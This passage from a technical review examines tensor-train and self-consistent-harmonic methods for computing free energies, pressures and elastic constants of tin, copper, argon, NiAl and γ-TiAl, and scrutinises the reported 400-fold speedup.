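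Melting is the most awkward omission. Real tin melts at 505 K, but the 2018 potential gives a melting point of only 368 K at zero pressure, and Ko and colleagues warn that it describes melting less well than earlier potentials did. If the quasi-harmonic value of 460 K were right for this potential, both crystals would be less stable than the liquid at the upper end of the boundary. Anharmonic effects may bring the crossing below the melting point, but the Calphy sweeps still continued to 600 K. A simulated crystal without surfaces or defects can stay solid well above its melting point, especially in a short run. If it melts during a sweep, the free energies beyond that temperature are no longer those of the crystal.

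The tensor-train calculation has the opposite limitation. It assumes that atoms stay near fixed sites, so it yields a free energy for solid tin at any temperature and does not show when the solid should have melted. To find a melting line, the team would need the free energy of liquid tin from another method. The revised method for alloys does not solve this problem, since Alexandrov and Petsev exclude melting and phase transitions from its scope.

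## The original method on the ordered alloys NiAl and TiAl

Truong and colleagues limited their 2025 results to crystals of identical atoms, but were optimistic about extending the method. In November 2026, two of the six researchers, Alexandrov and Petsev, published tests on two ordered alloys. The 2025 method, direct TT-cross, gave good energies for both alloys but not reliable pressures, and raising the rank did not solve the problem. Alexandrov and Petsev used a revised method, TT-SCHA, for their main results.

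### Two elements on interlocking sublattices

In an ordered alloy, each element has its own set of lattice sites, called a sublattice. NiAl has the B2 structure, in which one element sits at the corners of a cube and the other at its center, so an atom's eight nearest neighbors are all of the other element. γ-TiAl has the L1₀ structure, a face-centered cubic arrangement in which flat layers of titanium and aluminum alternate. The crystal is stretched by about 5% perpendicular to the layers. Each atom has four close neighbors of its own element in its layer and eight of the other element in the layers above and below.

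The rank-one formula extends easily to such crystals. Shifting the whole crystal rigidly still costs no energy, so the perfect lattice can still serve as the pivot, and the program only needs separate fibers for the two elements. In NiAl, where the three axes are equivalent, the formula becomes

$$Z \approx e^{-\beta U_0}\left(I_{\mathrm{Ni}}\, I_{\mathrm{Al}}\right)^{3N/2}.$$

In γ-TiAl one axis differs from the other two, so the calculation needs four fibers.

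The forces in both alloys come from embedded-atom potentials, which have the form

$$U = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} \varphi_{ij}(r_{ij}) + \sum_i F_i(\rho_i), \qquad \rho_i = \sum_{j \neq i} f_j(r_{ij}).$$

The function φ is the direct interaction between pairs of atoms, ρ_i is the electron density at atom i due to its neighbors, and F_i is the energy of embedding the atom in that density. Two elements require seven functions: three for the pairs, two for the densities and two for the embedding energies. The copper potential is a special case in which F is minus a square root, and the tin potential also depends on the angles between bonds.

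In *Development of an interatomic potential for the Ni-Al system*, Purja Pun and Mishin (2009) fitted the interaction between nickel and aluminum to the measured lattice parameter, cohesive energy and elastic constants of B2 NiAl, and to calculated formation energies of several compounds. Zope and Mishin adjusted 39 parameters to produce the TiAl potential, which they describe in *Interatomic potentials for atomistic simulations of the Ti-Al system*. They call γ-TiAl "probably a borderline case" for the embedded-atom form, which suits aluminum better than titanium. As in the earlier tests, the molecular dynamics runs used the same potentials.

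### Energy and pressure at rank one

Alexandrov and Petsev ran direct TT-cross at rank one from 100 to 800 K. The energy differed from molecular dynamics by at most 1 meV per atom for NiAl and 3 meV per atom for γ-TiAl.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because equipartition makes the energy almost independent of the coupling between vibrations. Adding the equipartition value to the energy of the motionless NiAl crystal gives the simulated energy to within 0.6 meV per atom at all six temperatures, without any integration. For γ-TiAl, the same shortcut is off by about 3 meV at 800 K. The rank-one tensor train did not clearly improve on this.

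The pressure test was much stricter. The team held each crystal at the volume where its static pressure is zero, so all the pressure came from vibrations. In copper at 9.49 g/cm³, static pressure made up about four-fifths of the total near room temperature. The simulated pressure of NiAl rose from 0.67 GPa at 100 K to 5.10 GPa at 800 K.

For NiAl, the result depended on the coordinates:

- In ordinary x, y and z coordinates, rank one gave a pressure 6 to 7% too low.
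- In normal-mode coordinates, where each variable describes a collective vibration of the whole cell, it gave a pressure 14 to 16% too high.

At 800 K these errors are roughly 0.3 GPa in one direction and 0.7 to 0.8 GPa in the other. For γ-TiAl the pressure was only 1 to 2% too high, though Alexandrov and Petsev do not specify the coordinates.

Neighbor spacing may explain why γ-TiAl did better. Rank one suits copper because all the nearest neighbors are equally far away and their springs stiffen together under compression. γ-TiAl is similar, with 12 close neighbors at distances that differ by less than 3%. In NiAl, the eight nearest neighbors are 2.45 Å away and the next six are 2.83 Å away, and the two groups consist of different elements, so their springs can stiffen at quite different rates.

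The error in normal-mode coordinates needs another explanation. Rank one is exact in those coordinates for ideal springs, so only anharmonic effects can cause an error. With a smooth potential, these effects should be about eight times weaker relative to the total pressure at 100 K than at 800 K, but the error hardly changes with temperature.

The NiAl potential is a likely cause, though Alexandrov and Petsev do not make this connection. LAMMPS reads the potential from a table and joins the entries with short curves, which leaves small irregularities at certain distances. Two distances between atoms in the perfect crystal, 4.005 and 4.696 Å, fall at such points. The team found that the thermal pressure per kelvin drops from 81 to 67 bar between low and high temperature, and that smoothing the pair function over 0.03 Å removes 91% of this anomaly. In a real simulation, thermal motion smooths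 out the irregularities. A rank-one fiber moves only one normal mode at a time, which in a 128-atom cell shifts each atom by about a twentieth of its usual thermal displacement. The fiber therefore stays close to the irregular points and gives them too much weight.

If this is right, much of the 14 to 16% error comes from one tabulated potential and may not apply to other alloys. It is still an error of the method, because molecular dynamics uses the same table without difficulty.

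### Higher ranks in a 54-atom cell

A tensor train of higher rank should recover the missing coupling. Alexandrov and Petsev tested this on a 54-atom cell of NiAl at 300 K, for which molecular dynamics gives a pressure of 1.96 GPa. Working in normal-mode coordinates, they first factored out the Boltzmann factor of a crystal with ideal springs, which can be integrated exactly. They then built a tensor train for the remaining factor, exp(−βW), where W is the true energy minus the energy of the springs.

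In these runs, the team chose the pivots with a search based on the maximum-volume rule, whereas the 2025 method places them in advance. They repeated the search from three random sets of starting pivots at each rank. They also tried two sets of springs, those of the crystal at rest and those adjusted to the thermal motion.

| Rank | Pressure error, springs at rest | Pressure error, adjusted springs | Largest condition number, springs at rest | Core-seconds per run, springs at rest |
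|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.5% | +10.9% | 1 | 64 |
| 2 | +2.9% | +2.6% | 1,600 | 182 |
| 3 | +2.8% | +2.9% | 3,700 | 443 |
| 4 | +2.2% | +2.2% | 26,000 | 935 |
| 6 | +2.0% | +2.0% | 510,000 | 2,124 |

The condition number is the factor by which inverting a pivot matrix can magnify a relative error. It rises steeply because each new pivot adds little new information, which brings the matrix closer to singular.

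Most of the improvement in pressure came at rank two, and higher ranks barely reduced the remaining error. The error in the free energy fell much further, from about 0.4 meV per atom at rank one to 0.003 meV at rank six with the springs at rest. The pressure is harder to compute accurately because it depends on the difference between free energies at two nearby volumes, here 0.4% above and below the volume of interest. An inconsistency of only 0.02 meV per atom between those two values changes the pressure by 2%.

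Monte Carlo sampling of the same exp(−βW) agreed with molecular dynamics to 0.3%, so the remaining 2% does not come from the springs or the formula. To test whether it came from using the same pivots at all three volumes, the team repeated the rank-four calculation with five sets of starting pivots and two volume steps, and ran a new search at each volume. The new searches shared only about 1% of their pivots with the old ones. With reused pivots, the average pressure was always 2.5 to 3.3% above the Monte Carlo value. With new pivots, it ranged from 6.6% below to 3.1% above, and individual runs scattered by 4 to 15%. Alexandrov and Petsev conclude that five sets are too few to establish whether reusing the pivots causes the bias.

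In the same runs, the rank-four train approximated the true function poorly, even though the train's integral was nearly right. At 200 random test points, the train's typical error was 82 to 100% of the function's typical size.

Two other variants failed completely. With fixed pivots at thermally displaced positions, the pressure ranged from −3.9 to 7.6 GPa across ranks two to eight. With searched pivots in x, y and z coordinates, the calculation diverged at every rank, giving about 44 times the correct pressure at rank one and no usable number at higher ranks.

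The pivots probably explain why this last result is so much worse than the error of only 6 to 7% in the same coordinates. The 2025 formula places its pivot on the perfect lattice, while a search from random starting points can miss the narrow peak of the Boltzmann factor. Missing the peak would make the integral too small, and its logarithm did come out too low by about 80 to 90.

Even the best variant was much slower than molecular dynamics. A rank-six run took 2,124 core-seconds to calculate a pressure with a 2% error. For a 54-atom cell at 800 K, 120 picoseconds of molecular dynamics took 6 seconds on a workstation and gave the pressure with a statistical error of 0.7%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the tensor-train code was written in Python and also calculated a free energy.

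### Many weak couplings in one exponential

Alexandrov and Petsev attribute the difficulty to the number of couplings between vibrations. Normal modes remove the coupling between ideal springs, but the anharmonic part of the energy still couples every mode to every other. Each coupling is weak, but the 54-atom cell has 159 modes and therefore 12,561 pairs, and the 128-atom cell has 72,390 pairs.

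A simplified calculation shows how this affects the rank. Cut the chain of coordinates in two, and suppose that m independent couplings cross the cut, each of the form c_j s_j t_j, where s_j depends only on the left side and t_j only on the right. Then

$$e^{-\beta \sum_j c_j s_j t_j} = \prod_{j=1}^{m}\left(1 - \beta c_j s_j t_j + \cdots\right).$$

Multiplying out the product gives 1, then m terms with a single coupling, then terms with two couplings, and so on. As with a single coupling, each term can add one to the rank. Even if each factor keeps only its first two terms, ten couplings give 1,024 terms. When the couplings are very weak, the terms with two or more of them may be negligible, but m + 1 terms remain. If the energy couples the modes only through products of one function from each side, m can be as large as 79 for 159 modes cut in the middle, whereas none of the tests went beyond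 rank eight.

Going back to x, y and z coordinates does not avoid the problem. Each atom is then coupled only to atoms within the range of the potential, so there are fewer couplings, but they include the full strength of the bonds.

The poor fit at rank four supports this explanation. But the team did not measure how the required rank grows with crystal size, because all runs above rank one used the 54-atom cell. The free energy converged quickly, so a low rank can be enough for the integral even when the function itself needs a much higher one. In these tests, the unstable choice of pivots limited the accuracy of the pressure at least as much as the low rank did.

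### Consequences for copper, argon and tin

The argument about couplings does not require two elements. The vibrations of copper, argon and tin are also coupled anharmonically, and a pure element can have interlocking sublattices too. Gray tin has two, and each atom's four nearest neighbors all lie on the other sublattice.

Alexandrov and Petsev nevertheless write that the Boltzmann factor of the three one-element crystals "has rank one or two". The 2025 tests support only the weaker claim that a train of rank one or two was enough to match, on a plot, the simulated energies and total pressures of copper and argon and the phase boundary of tin. In NiAl, the rank-two train gave the pressure to within 3%, although the Boltzmann factor almost certainly has a much higher rank.

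The error in the thermal pressure for NiAl was 6 to 7% in the same kind of coordinates. An error of that size would be hard to see on the 2025 plots, because at 300 K it would change the total pressure by a little over 1% for copper at 9.49 g/cm³ and by less than 0.5% for argon.

The 2025 results may still be correct. Copper's equally distant neighbors favor rank one, and the small error for γ-TiAl suggests that even a second element adds little error in a nearly close-packed crystal. Alexandrov and Petsev did not repeat the copper, argon or tin calculations with normal modes, higher ranks or different pivots, so the size of the errors in those crystals is unknown. The simplest check would be to run the copper calculation at the volume where the static pressure is zero and publish the pressures as numbers.

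The most useful check for argon would be to vary the shift δ between the two fixed pivots, because fixed pivots gave very different pressures for NiAl.

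## The revised method on NiAl and TiAl

TT-SCHA, the revised method of Alexandrov and Petsev, starts from a model of coupled springs that accounts for most of the thermal behavior, then adds corrections. It uses tensor trains for only one part of the integrals, instead of building a tensor train for the Boltzmann factor of the whole crystal. For both alloys, its free energies came within 0.13 meV per atom of the values from simulations of 65,536 atoms.

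### Springs adjusted to the thermal motion

In the simplest model of a vibrating crystal, the spring stiffnesses come from the curvature of the potential energy at the lattice sites. This works at low temperature, but in a hot crystal the atoms move into regions where the curvature is different, so those stiffnesses are no longer the best choice.

The self-consistent harmonic approximation (SCHA) uses the average curvature over the region that the atoms visit. Errea, Calandra and Mauri credit the idea to D. J. Hooton in *Anharmonic free energies and phonon dispersions from the stochastic self-consistent harmonic approximation* (2013). The model energy for displacements u from the lattice sites is

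$$U_\Phi = U_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u^{\mathsf T}\Phi\,u,$$

where the matrix Φ holds the stiffness between every pair of coordinates. The Boltzmann factor of this model is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution that is wider for softer springs and higher temperatures. The SCHA requires

$$\Phi = \langle \nabla^2 U \rangle_\Phi,$$

where ∇²U is the curvature of the true potential and the brackets denote its average over the Gaussian. Because Φ appears on both sides, the program starts with the curvature at the lattice sites, calculates the Gaussian, averages the curvature over it, and repeats with the new stiffness. For NiAl, each round left only about 9% of the previous error.

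This choice of stiffness follows from the Gibbs–Bogoliubov inequality,

$$F \le F_{\mathrm{GB}} = F_\Phi + \langle U - U_\Phi \rangle_\Phi,$$

where F_Φ is the free energy of the springs. Any set of springs gives an upper bound on the true free energy, and as *An Assessment of Approximate Methods for Anharmonic Free Energies* (2019) explains, the method looks for the lowest one. The springs are coupled, so the model includes the correlated motion that the rank-one formula leaves out.

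One atom in a one-dimensional well shows the effect (this example is not from any of the papers). Its potential is U = ½x² + x⁴/24, with kT = 1. The curvature at the bottom is 1. The SCHA sets the stiffness Φ equal to the average curvature, 1 + ½⟨x²⟩. Since ⟨x²⟩ = 1/Φ, Φ = 1 + 1/(2Φ), which gives Φ = 1.366. The exact free energy is −0.8344. A spring of stiffness 1 gives −0.9189, which is 0.085 too low, while the SCHA gives −0.8300, which is only 0.004 too high.

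The adjustment is smaller in the alloys. At 800 K, the average stiffness exceeds its value at the lattice sites by 3.6% in NiAl and 2.8% in γ-TiAl. Individual vibrations change more. In the 128-atom NiAl cell, the frequency of the softest vibration rises from 2.30 to 2.77 THz.

### The cubic term and the three terms of order T³

The springs leave a remainder W = U − U_Φ. Its effect on the free energy is given exactly by

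$$F = F_\Phi - kT \ln \left\langle e^{-\beta W} \right\rangle_\Phi.$$

Alexandrov and Petsev had tried to integrate this exponential with a tensor train, which gave unreliable pressures. In TT-SCHA they expand the logarithm in cumulants, combinations of averages of powers of W:

$$F = F_{\mathrm{GB}} + F_b + (F_{4a} + F_{4b} + F_{4c}) + O(T^4).$$

The self-consistent condition removes the quadratic part of W, and the symmetry of the lattice removes the linear part. The first correction is therefore the cubic term,

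$$F_b = -\frac{kT}{12} \sum_{k,l,m} X_{klm}^2.$$

X contains the averaged third derivatives of the energy, divided by kT and scaled by the widths of the vibrations. Third derivatives describe lopsided energy wells, such as the well of a bond that resists compression more than stretching. The term is always negative, so it lowers the upper bound toward the true free energy, and its size grows roughly as T².

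Three terms grow as T³: F₄ₐ contains fourth derivatives, F₄b combines third and fourth derivatives, and F₄c contains third derivatives four times. In a 108-atom cell of γ-TiAl at 800 K, they are −23.9, +62.8 and −58.6 meV, which partly cancel to give −19.7 meV. Leaving out only F₄b or only F₄c would therefore cause a larger error than leaving out all three.

In the one-atom example, symmetry removes the cubic term, and F₄ₐ is −0.006. Adding F₄ₐ moves the free energy from 0.004 above the exact value to 0.002 below it. The corrected free energy is more accurate but no longer an upper bound.

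Expanding the logarithm avoids the high ranks that the original method could not handle, because each cumulant needs only averages of derivatives. In an embedded-atom potential, these derivatives involve one atom and its neighbors.

The pressures at 800 K show how quickly the terms shrink:

| Contribution to the pressure at 800 K (GPa) | NiAl | γ-TiAl |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistent springs | 4.920 | 3.863 |
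| Cubic term | 0.166 | 0.163 |
| Three T³ terms | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| Total | 5.115 | 4.048 |
| Molecular dynamics, 1,024 atoms | 5.125 ± 0.006 | 4.042 ± 0.003 |

From 100 to 800 K, the total differs from molecular dynamics by at most 0.5% for NiAl and 0.17% for γ-TiAl. The original method's rank-one errors for NiAl were 6 to 16%.

Alexandrov and Petsev also checked the free energy in smaller cells, using thermodynamic integration from the self-consistent springs to the true potential. At 800 K, the free energy from the springs and the cubic term differed from the sampled value by 31.5 ± 2.9 meV for the whole 128-atom NiAl cell. Adding the T³ terms reduced the difference to 6.3 meV, about two standard errors.

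Other researchers also correct the SCHA free energy, for example in *First-order correction to the self-consistent harmonic approximation free energy* (2026), a paper on scandium fluoride. *Mode-coupling theory of lattice dynamics for classical and quantum crystals* (2023) describes the SCHA as widely used for anharmonic crystals but cautions that higher-order corrections are harder to justify, especially when the vibrations are far from Gaussian. NiAl and γ-TiAl are mild cases, since the springs alone account for about 95% of the pressure at 800 K.

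### Where the tensor trains enter

TT-SCHA calculates the Gaussian averages by numerical integration, which is possible because an embedded-atom energy splits into two convenient parts. Stochastic versions of the SCHA instead estimate these averages from random samples.

The first part consists of functions of the distance between two atoms. It includes the direct pair interaction and the portion of the embedding energy linear in the electron density. The average for each pair depends only on the two atoms' relative motion, so it is an integral over three coordinates. An ordinary grid with 24 points per axis has 13,824 points, which a computer handles easily. NiAl requires 336 such integrals.

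The second part is the rest of the embedding energy, which the program approximates with TT-cross. It depends on the displacements of all the neighbors together, and in NiAl the program keeps 168 neighbors, or 504 coordinates. This energy is close to a quadratic function of the change in electron density at the central atom. Alexandrov and Petsev choose coordinates in which that change is nearly a sum of one-variable functions. The square of such a sum needs a tensor train of rank three at most, and they allow up to six, or ten for the pressure. A low rank is enough because the first five coordinates account for about 97% or more of the variation.

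The tensor trains therefore play a much smaller role than they did in 2025. For NiAl at 300 K, the part they handle contributes 0.5% of the stiffness and 0.7% of the pressure. This part is still necessary at this level of accuracy, because omitting it changes the free energy of NiAl by 0.4 to 0.7 meV per atom and the pressure by 66 to 120 MPa between 600 and 1000 K. Most of the improvement over the original method comes from the self-consistent springs and the cumulant expansion rather than from a better tensor train.

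### Why the cost does not grow with the crystal

In a perfect crystal, all atoms on one sublattice have the same surroundings. Each alloy has two sublattices, so the program builds tensor trains for two atoms, one from each sublattice, however large the crystal is. It stores the stiffness matrix as a short list of forces between each of these atoms and its neighbors.

The size of the crystal affects only the step in which the program calculates how the atoms move together. This step uses a Fourier transform to separate the motion into waves, and inverts only a 6 × 6 matrix at each wave vector. For NiAl, finding the self-consistent springs took 69 to 72 seconds on one core for cells of 250 to 65,536 atoms, and 81 seconds for 524,288 atoms. An earlier version of the program, which stored the full matrix, took 1,183 seconds for 1,024 atoms.

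For an infinite crystal, the sums over wave vectors in the correction terms become integrals. Alexandrov and Petsev evaluate them at points from a Sobol sequence, which covers a region more evenly than random points do, with a few fixed random shifts. This step introduces a small error similar to sampling error, although they describe the method as free of sampling error. They estimate the error at 0.2% for the cubic term and 1 to 2% for parts of the T³ terms, which at 800 K is only a few thousandths of a meV per atom.

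### The Frenkel–Ladd reference

The main test compares absolute free energies, which the team did not do for copper, argon or tin. The reference comes from the Frenkel–Ladd method, which *Determination of phase diagrams via computer simulation* (2009) calls the standard way to compute the free energy of solids. Its starting point is the crystal of independent springs, whose free energy, for a single element, is

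$$F_E = 3NkT \ln \frac{\hbar\omega}{kT},$$

where ω is the frequency of the springs and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Thermodynamic integration from these springs to the real crystal includes all anharmonic effects, as *Free energy of grain boundary phases* (2018) notes, so it can test a series that leaves some of them out.

Alexandrov and Petsev ran the chain of simulations for 65,536 atoms of each alloy at 600 K, with a statistical error of 0.004 meV per atom. They extended the result up to 1000 K with the average energy E from ordinary simulations:

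$$\frac{F(T)}{T} = \frac{F(T_0)}{T_0} - \int_{T_0}^{T} \frac{E(T')}{T'^2}\, dT', \qquad T_0 = 600\ \mathrm{K}.$$

*Step free energies at faceted solid surfaces* (2017) uses the same shortcut for copper surfaces, because a full chain at every temperature would be inefficient. The shortcut also means that only one of the five reference free energies is an independent absolute value. The other four test how the free energy changes with temperature.

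The volume of each crystal was fixed so that the pressure was close to zero at 600 K. The table gives the simulated pressure and the difference between TT-SCHA and the simulations:

| T (K) | NiAl: pressure (GPa) | NiAl: ΔF (meV/atom) | NiAl: ΔP (MPa) | γ-TiAl: pressure (GPa) | γ-TiAl: ΔF (meV/atom) | γ-TiAl: ΔP (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.00 | −0.12 | −5.0 | 0.00 | −0.11 | −4.6 |
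| 700 | 0.63 | −0.12 | −9.0 | 0.54 | −0.12 | −3.8 |
| 800 | 1.25 | −0.13 | −15.6 | 1.07 | −0.13 | −2.2 |
| 900 | 1.86 | −0.13 | −14.6 | 1.60 | −0.12 | −2.1 |
| 1000 | 2.47 | −0.13 | −20.0 | 2.13 | −0.12 | −6.0 |

Before the calculation, Alexandrov and Petsev had set limits of 0.15 meV per atom for the free energy, 0.5 meV per atom for the energy and 0.005k per atom for the entropy. The largest differences were:

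- 0.13 meV per atom in the free energy of both alloys
- 0.23 meV per atom in the energy of NiAl and 0.14 meV in that of γ-TiAl
- 0.0012k per atom in the entropy of NiAl and 0.0021k in that of γ-TiAl

All of these pass, though the free energy passes only narrowly. No such limit was set for the pressure difference. One TT-SCHA run over the whole temperature range used 420 to 500 times fewer core-seconds than the simulations.

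The agreement is very good, since an error of 0.13 meV per atom would move a phase boundary by about 2 K, by the conversion used for tin. But the difference at 600 K is almost 30 times the statistical error of the reference, and it has the same sign and nearly the same size at every temperature in both alloys. The missing terms of the series can't easily explain such a constant difference, because terms of order T⁴ would grow nearly eightfold between 600 and 1000 K.

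In a single run without the T³ terms, the free energy of NiAl differed from the reference by only 0.01 meV per atom at 600 K, but by 0.34 meV at 1000 K. Including the terms clearly improves how the free energy changes with temperature. The close match without them at 600 K looks like a coincidence, with the error from omitting them cancelling a constant offset of about 0.12 meV. Alexandrov and Petsev do not explain the offset.

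### Pivot scatter and the NiAl pressure

TT-cross gives slightly different results from different starting pivots, so the team ran every calculation with three random sets of pivots and averaged the results. This took 90 runs across two alloys, five temperatures and three volumes. The pressure typically scattered by 2.4 MPa for NiAl and 3.5 MPa for γ-TiAl, and by at most 8.9 MPa. The free energy of the springs scattered by at most 0.013 meV per atom. Neither more sweeps along the chain nor a higher rank clearly reduced the pressure scatter, so the team treats it as the method's noise floor.

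This scatter is about as large as the pressure differences for γ-TiAl. It is too small to explain the difference for NiAl, which grows from 5 MPa at 600 K to 20 MPa (0.8% of the pressure) at 1000 K.

The missing T⁴ terms are an obvious possible cause of the pressure differences. Alexandrov and Petsev roughly estimated these terms by assuming that each order is smaller than the one before by the same factor. Adding this estimate reduces the NiAl difference to between 2 and 8 MPa, but for γ-TiAl it overcorrects at the higher temperatures and leaves the pressure up to 5 MPa too high. Alexandrov and Petsev conclude that the cause is not established.

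### Two errors in the team's own simulations

While checking a 128-atom cell of NiAl at 800 K, Alexandrov and Petsev ran the Frenkel–Ladd chain in two ways. One used molecular dynamics with a Langevin thermostat, which applies friction and random kicks to the atoms. The other used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the atoms random momenta, follows their motion for a set time, and then accepts or rejects the new arrangement. Both should give the same free energy, but their results differed by 15.1 ± 3.4 meV for the whole cell. The TT-SCHA value was 5 meV above the Monte Carlo result and 8 meV below the molecular dynamics result.

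To find the cause, they replaced the potential with ideal springs, for which the exact answer is known. Both chains failed.

The molecular dynamics result was 16.0 ± 2.4 meV too high because of a thermostat option in LAMMPS that keeps the random forces from pushing the whole crystal. The option subtracts the same force from every atom, whatever its mass. In a crystal of heavy nickel and light aluminum atoms, this upsets the balance between the random forces and friction. Turning the option off removed the error, and so did giving both elements the same mass.

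The Monte Carlo result was 21.9 ± 6.5 meV too low because every trajectory had the same length. Some vibrations completed almost a whole number of half-periods in that time, so they ended near their starting point or its mirror image, and the simulation hardly explored their other amplitudes. Randomizing the trajectory lengths solved the problem.

With both corrections, the chains agreed on the real alloy to within 1.8 ± 3.8 meV. The Monte Carlo value had barely changed, so the thermostat option had caused the whole original gap. The corrected value is 3.3 ± 1.5 meV per cell (0.026 meV per atom) below the TT-SCHA value.

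Alexandrov and Petsev say their tensor-train result exposed the two artifacts. This is partly right, because the result differed from the molecular dynamics chain by more than three standard errors. But the two chains also differed from each other, and the test on ideal springs identified both causes.

The thermostat error matters for other simulations of crystals whose atoms have unequal masses. It should not affect the reference free energies in *JANUS* (2026), a paper on a neural network that samples disordered materials. *JANUS* also computes these energies using the Frenkel–Ladd method with Langevin dynamics, but for crystals of pure nickel and pure chromium.

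It is unclear whether the same thermostat option explains the offset of 0.12 meV per atom in the 65,536-atom test. The offset has the right sign, and its size matches the error in the 128-atom cell, where 15 meV is 0.12 meV per atom. However, the force that the option subtracts from each atom shrinks as the crystal grows. If the error per cell stays about the same, the error per atom would be 512 times smaller in the large cell. The offset is also just as large in γ-TiAl, where the masses differ less. Alexandrov and Petsev do not say which setting the large simulations used.

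The corrected 128-atom test suggests that the offset does not come from the series. In that test, TT-SCHA was slightly above the sampled free energy, not below it, and the gap was about five times smaller. The remaining possible sources are the large simulations and the steps in TT-SCHA that are specific to an infinite crystal.

### Thermal expansion

Alexandrov and Petsev calculated the pressure at several volumes to find each crystal's zero-pressure volume at temperatures between 300 and 1000 K. For γ-TiAl, they could compare the thermal expansion with values that Zope and Mishin had calculated from the same potential using Monte Carlo sampling and the quasi-harmonic approximation. Monte Carlo sampling treats the atoms classically and includes all anharmonic effects. The quasi-harmonic approximation includes quantum effects but becomes less accurate at high temperature.

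| Linear expansion of γ-TiAl since 400 K (%) | 600 K | 800 K | 1000 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| TT-SCHA | 0.314 | 0.662 | 1.038 |
| Monte Carlo | 0.32 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| Quasi-harmonic | 0.30 | 0.67 | 1.18 |

TT-SCHA matches the Monte Carlo values about as closely as their two decimal places allow. The test is most informative at 1000 K, where the quasi-harmonic value is clearly too high. The setups differ slightly because Alexandrov and Petsev fixed the ratio of the crystal's axes at 1.0485, while the potential's equilibrium value is 1.047. They did not compare their NiAl results with Monte Carlo values. In their calculation, NiAl expands by 1.0% between 300 and 1000 K.

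### Elastic constants

Elastic constants measure how strongly a crystal resists a small deformation. C₁₁, for example, measures its resistance to stretching along one axis while its width in the other directions stays fixed. Truong and colleagues reported no elastic constants in 2025, so these are the first mechanical properties from this line of work.

Alexandrov and Petsev deformed each crystal by 1% in several ways and calculated how much the free energy rose. For a stretch e along one axis, it rises by ½C₁₁e² per unit volume. For γ-TiAl they obtained:

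| | 300 K | 600 K | 1000 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₁₁ (GPa) | 171 | 144 | 115 |
| C₃₃ (GPa) | 198 | 180 | 156 |
| C₄₄ (GPa) | 81 | 69 | 56 |

C₃₃ is the resistance to stretching perpendicular to the atomic layers, and C₄₄ is a resistance to shear. C₁₁ falls by a third over this range. NiAl softens much less, and its C₁₁ falls from 189 to 172 GPa.

Their abstract reports agreement with published elastic constants to within 1 GPa. That agreement comes from a separate calculation for motionless crystals at absolute zero, which reproduced all six constants that Zope and Mishin published for their γ-TiAl potential. The calculation confirms that the team deformed the crystal correctly, but it does not test TT-SCHA because it used no tensor trains or thermal averages. The team did not compare its constants at 300 to 1000 K with other simulations or with measurements.

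The elastic constants are also noisy at 1000 K. A 1% stretch raises the free energy of γ-TiAl by less than 1 meV per atom, so a small error in the free energy has a large effect on the constants. Independent errors of 0.013 meV per atom, the largest pivot scatter in the main test, would change C₁₁ by about 3 GPa, which is close to the scatter the team found.

With three sets of pivots, the results at 1000 K failed two of the accuracy rules set in advance, so six more sets were run. The scatter of a single run still exceeded the 3 GPa limit for some NiAl constants, and two ways of calculating C₁₁ − C₁₂ for NiAl still differed by 3.3 GPa, also above a 3 GPa limit. The averages over all nine sets passed new rules, written before the extra runs, and have a standard error of at most 1.7 GPa.

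### Where the method applies

TT-SCHA expands around one crystal structure that the user supplies. Alexandrov and Petsev recommend it only for solids well below melting, and they exclude phase transitions and defects around which the atoms shift strongly. The 2025 tin calculation is therefore outside the method's stated scope.

The revised method is also less general than the 2025 method in the choice of potential. Alexandrov and Petsev have shown that TT-SCHA works for two embedded-atom potentials. Their argument for low rank does not cover other kinds, because the division into pairs and a small remainder relies on the embedded-atom formula.

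They have no proof that the series converges, and they expect it to diverge if continued far enough. As a practical check, they compare the T³ terms in the free energy with the cubic term. The ratio rises from 0.08 at 600 K to 0.13 at 1000 K for NiAl and from 0.06 to 0.09 for γ-TiAl. They make no claims for cases where the ratio is not small. Like the 2025 tests, the calculations are classical. They also omit the electrons' contribution to the heat capacity.

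None of the tests involved extreme pressure. The highest, about 5 GPa in NiAl at 800 K, came from heating a crystal at fixed volume rather than compressing it. Stronger compression may well suit the method because it reduces the vibrations, but nobody has published such a test.

The Python code is available from Alexandrov on request, so other groups can't download it directly to repeat the calculations. The two researchers disclose that they prepared the article with the help of Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model from Anthropic.

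## How the 400-fold speedup was measured

The factor of 400 is based on one pair of computing times, both for the tin phase diagram. Truong and colleagues write that their method took "about 5 core hours" and the molecular dynamics took 2,560, a ratio of 512. The only other timing they give is the word "seconds" in the abstract.

Los Alamos National Laboratory changed this to "more than 400 times faster" in its release. The preprint, the release and the published abstract don't explain where 400 comes from. It may be a cautious round number. If "about 5" core-hours means between 4.5 and 5.5, the ratio is between 465 and 569, so "more than 400" is still correct. However, the release's wording is too broad because it applies the factor to copper, argon and tin, while the team reported a comparison only for tin.

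### Seconds and core-hours

The release also contrasts "seconds" with "thousands of hours", but these describe jobs of different sizes. The tin calculation used temperature steps of 25 K. If the grid ran from 100 to 600 K and covered all 41 pressures and both crystal forms, it had 1,722 points. Five core-hours is 18,000 core-seconds, or about 10 per point. So "seconds" fairly describes one point, while "thousands of hours" refers to the whole diagram. Nobody has claimed the speedup of nearly a million that would come from comparing 10 seconds with 2,560 hours.

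Core-hours are also not hours of waiting. On a 64-core machine, 2,560 core-hours take 40 hours.

### What the 2,560 core-hours bought

The reference boundary needed 82 temperature sweeps, one for each crystal form at each pressure. The sweeps averaged about 31 core-hours each, which is a lot for runs of this length. Each sweep has at least 110,000 steps (10,000 to equilibrate and 50,000 in each direction), so each step took about one core-second.

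For comparison, in the alloy study Alexandrov and Petsev simulated 1,024 atoms of NiAl for 120 picoseconds in about 130 core-seconds, or roughly a microsecond of core time per atom per step. The tin potential is slower because it depends on the angles between bonds. If it takes ten times as long, one core-second per step is still enough for about 100,000 atoms. Calphy, the program that ran the sweeps, also has to calculate a starting free energy for each sweep. Even if that tripled the number of steps, the estimate would still be about 30,000 atoms.

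The tin crystals may have been very large, or the simulations may have used their processors inefficiently, as happens when a small crystal is divided among many cores. The figure of 2,560 could also be the number of reserved cores multiplied by the elapsed hours, since it equals 64 × 40 and 128 × 20, but this is a guess.

A large reference crystal raises the ratio without improving the tensor-train result. Once the crystal is larger than the range of the forces, neither the energy needed to move one atom nor the rank-one free energy per atom depends on the crystal's size.

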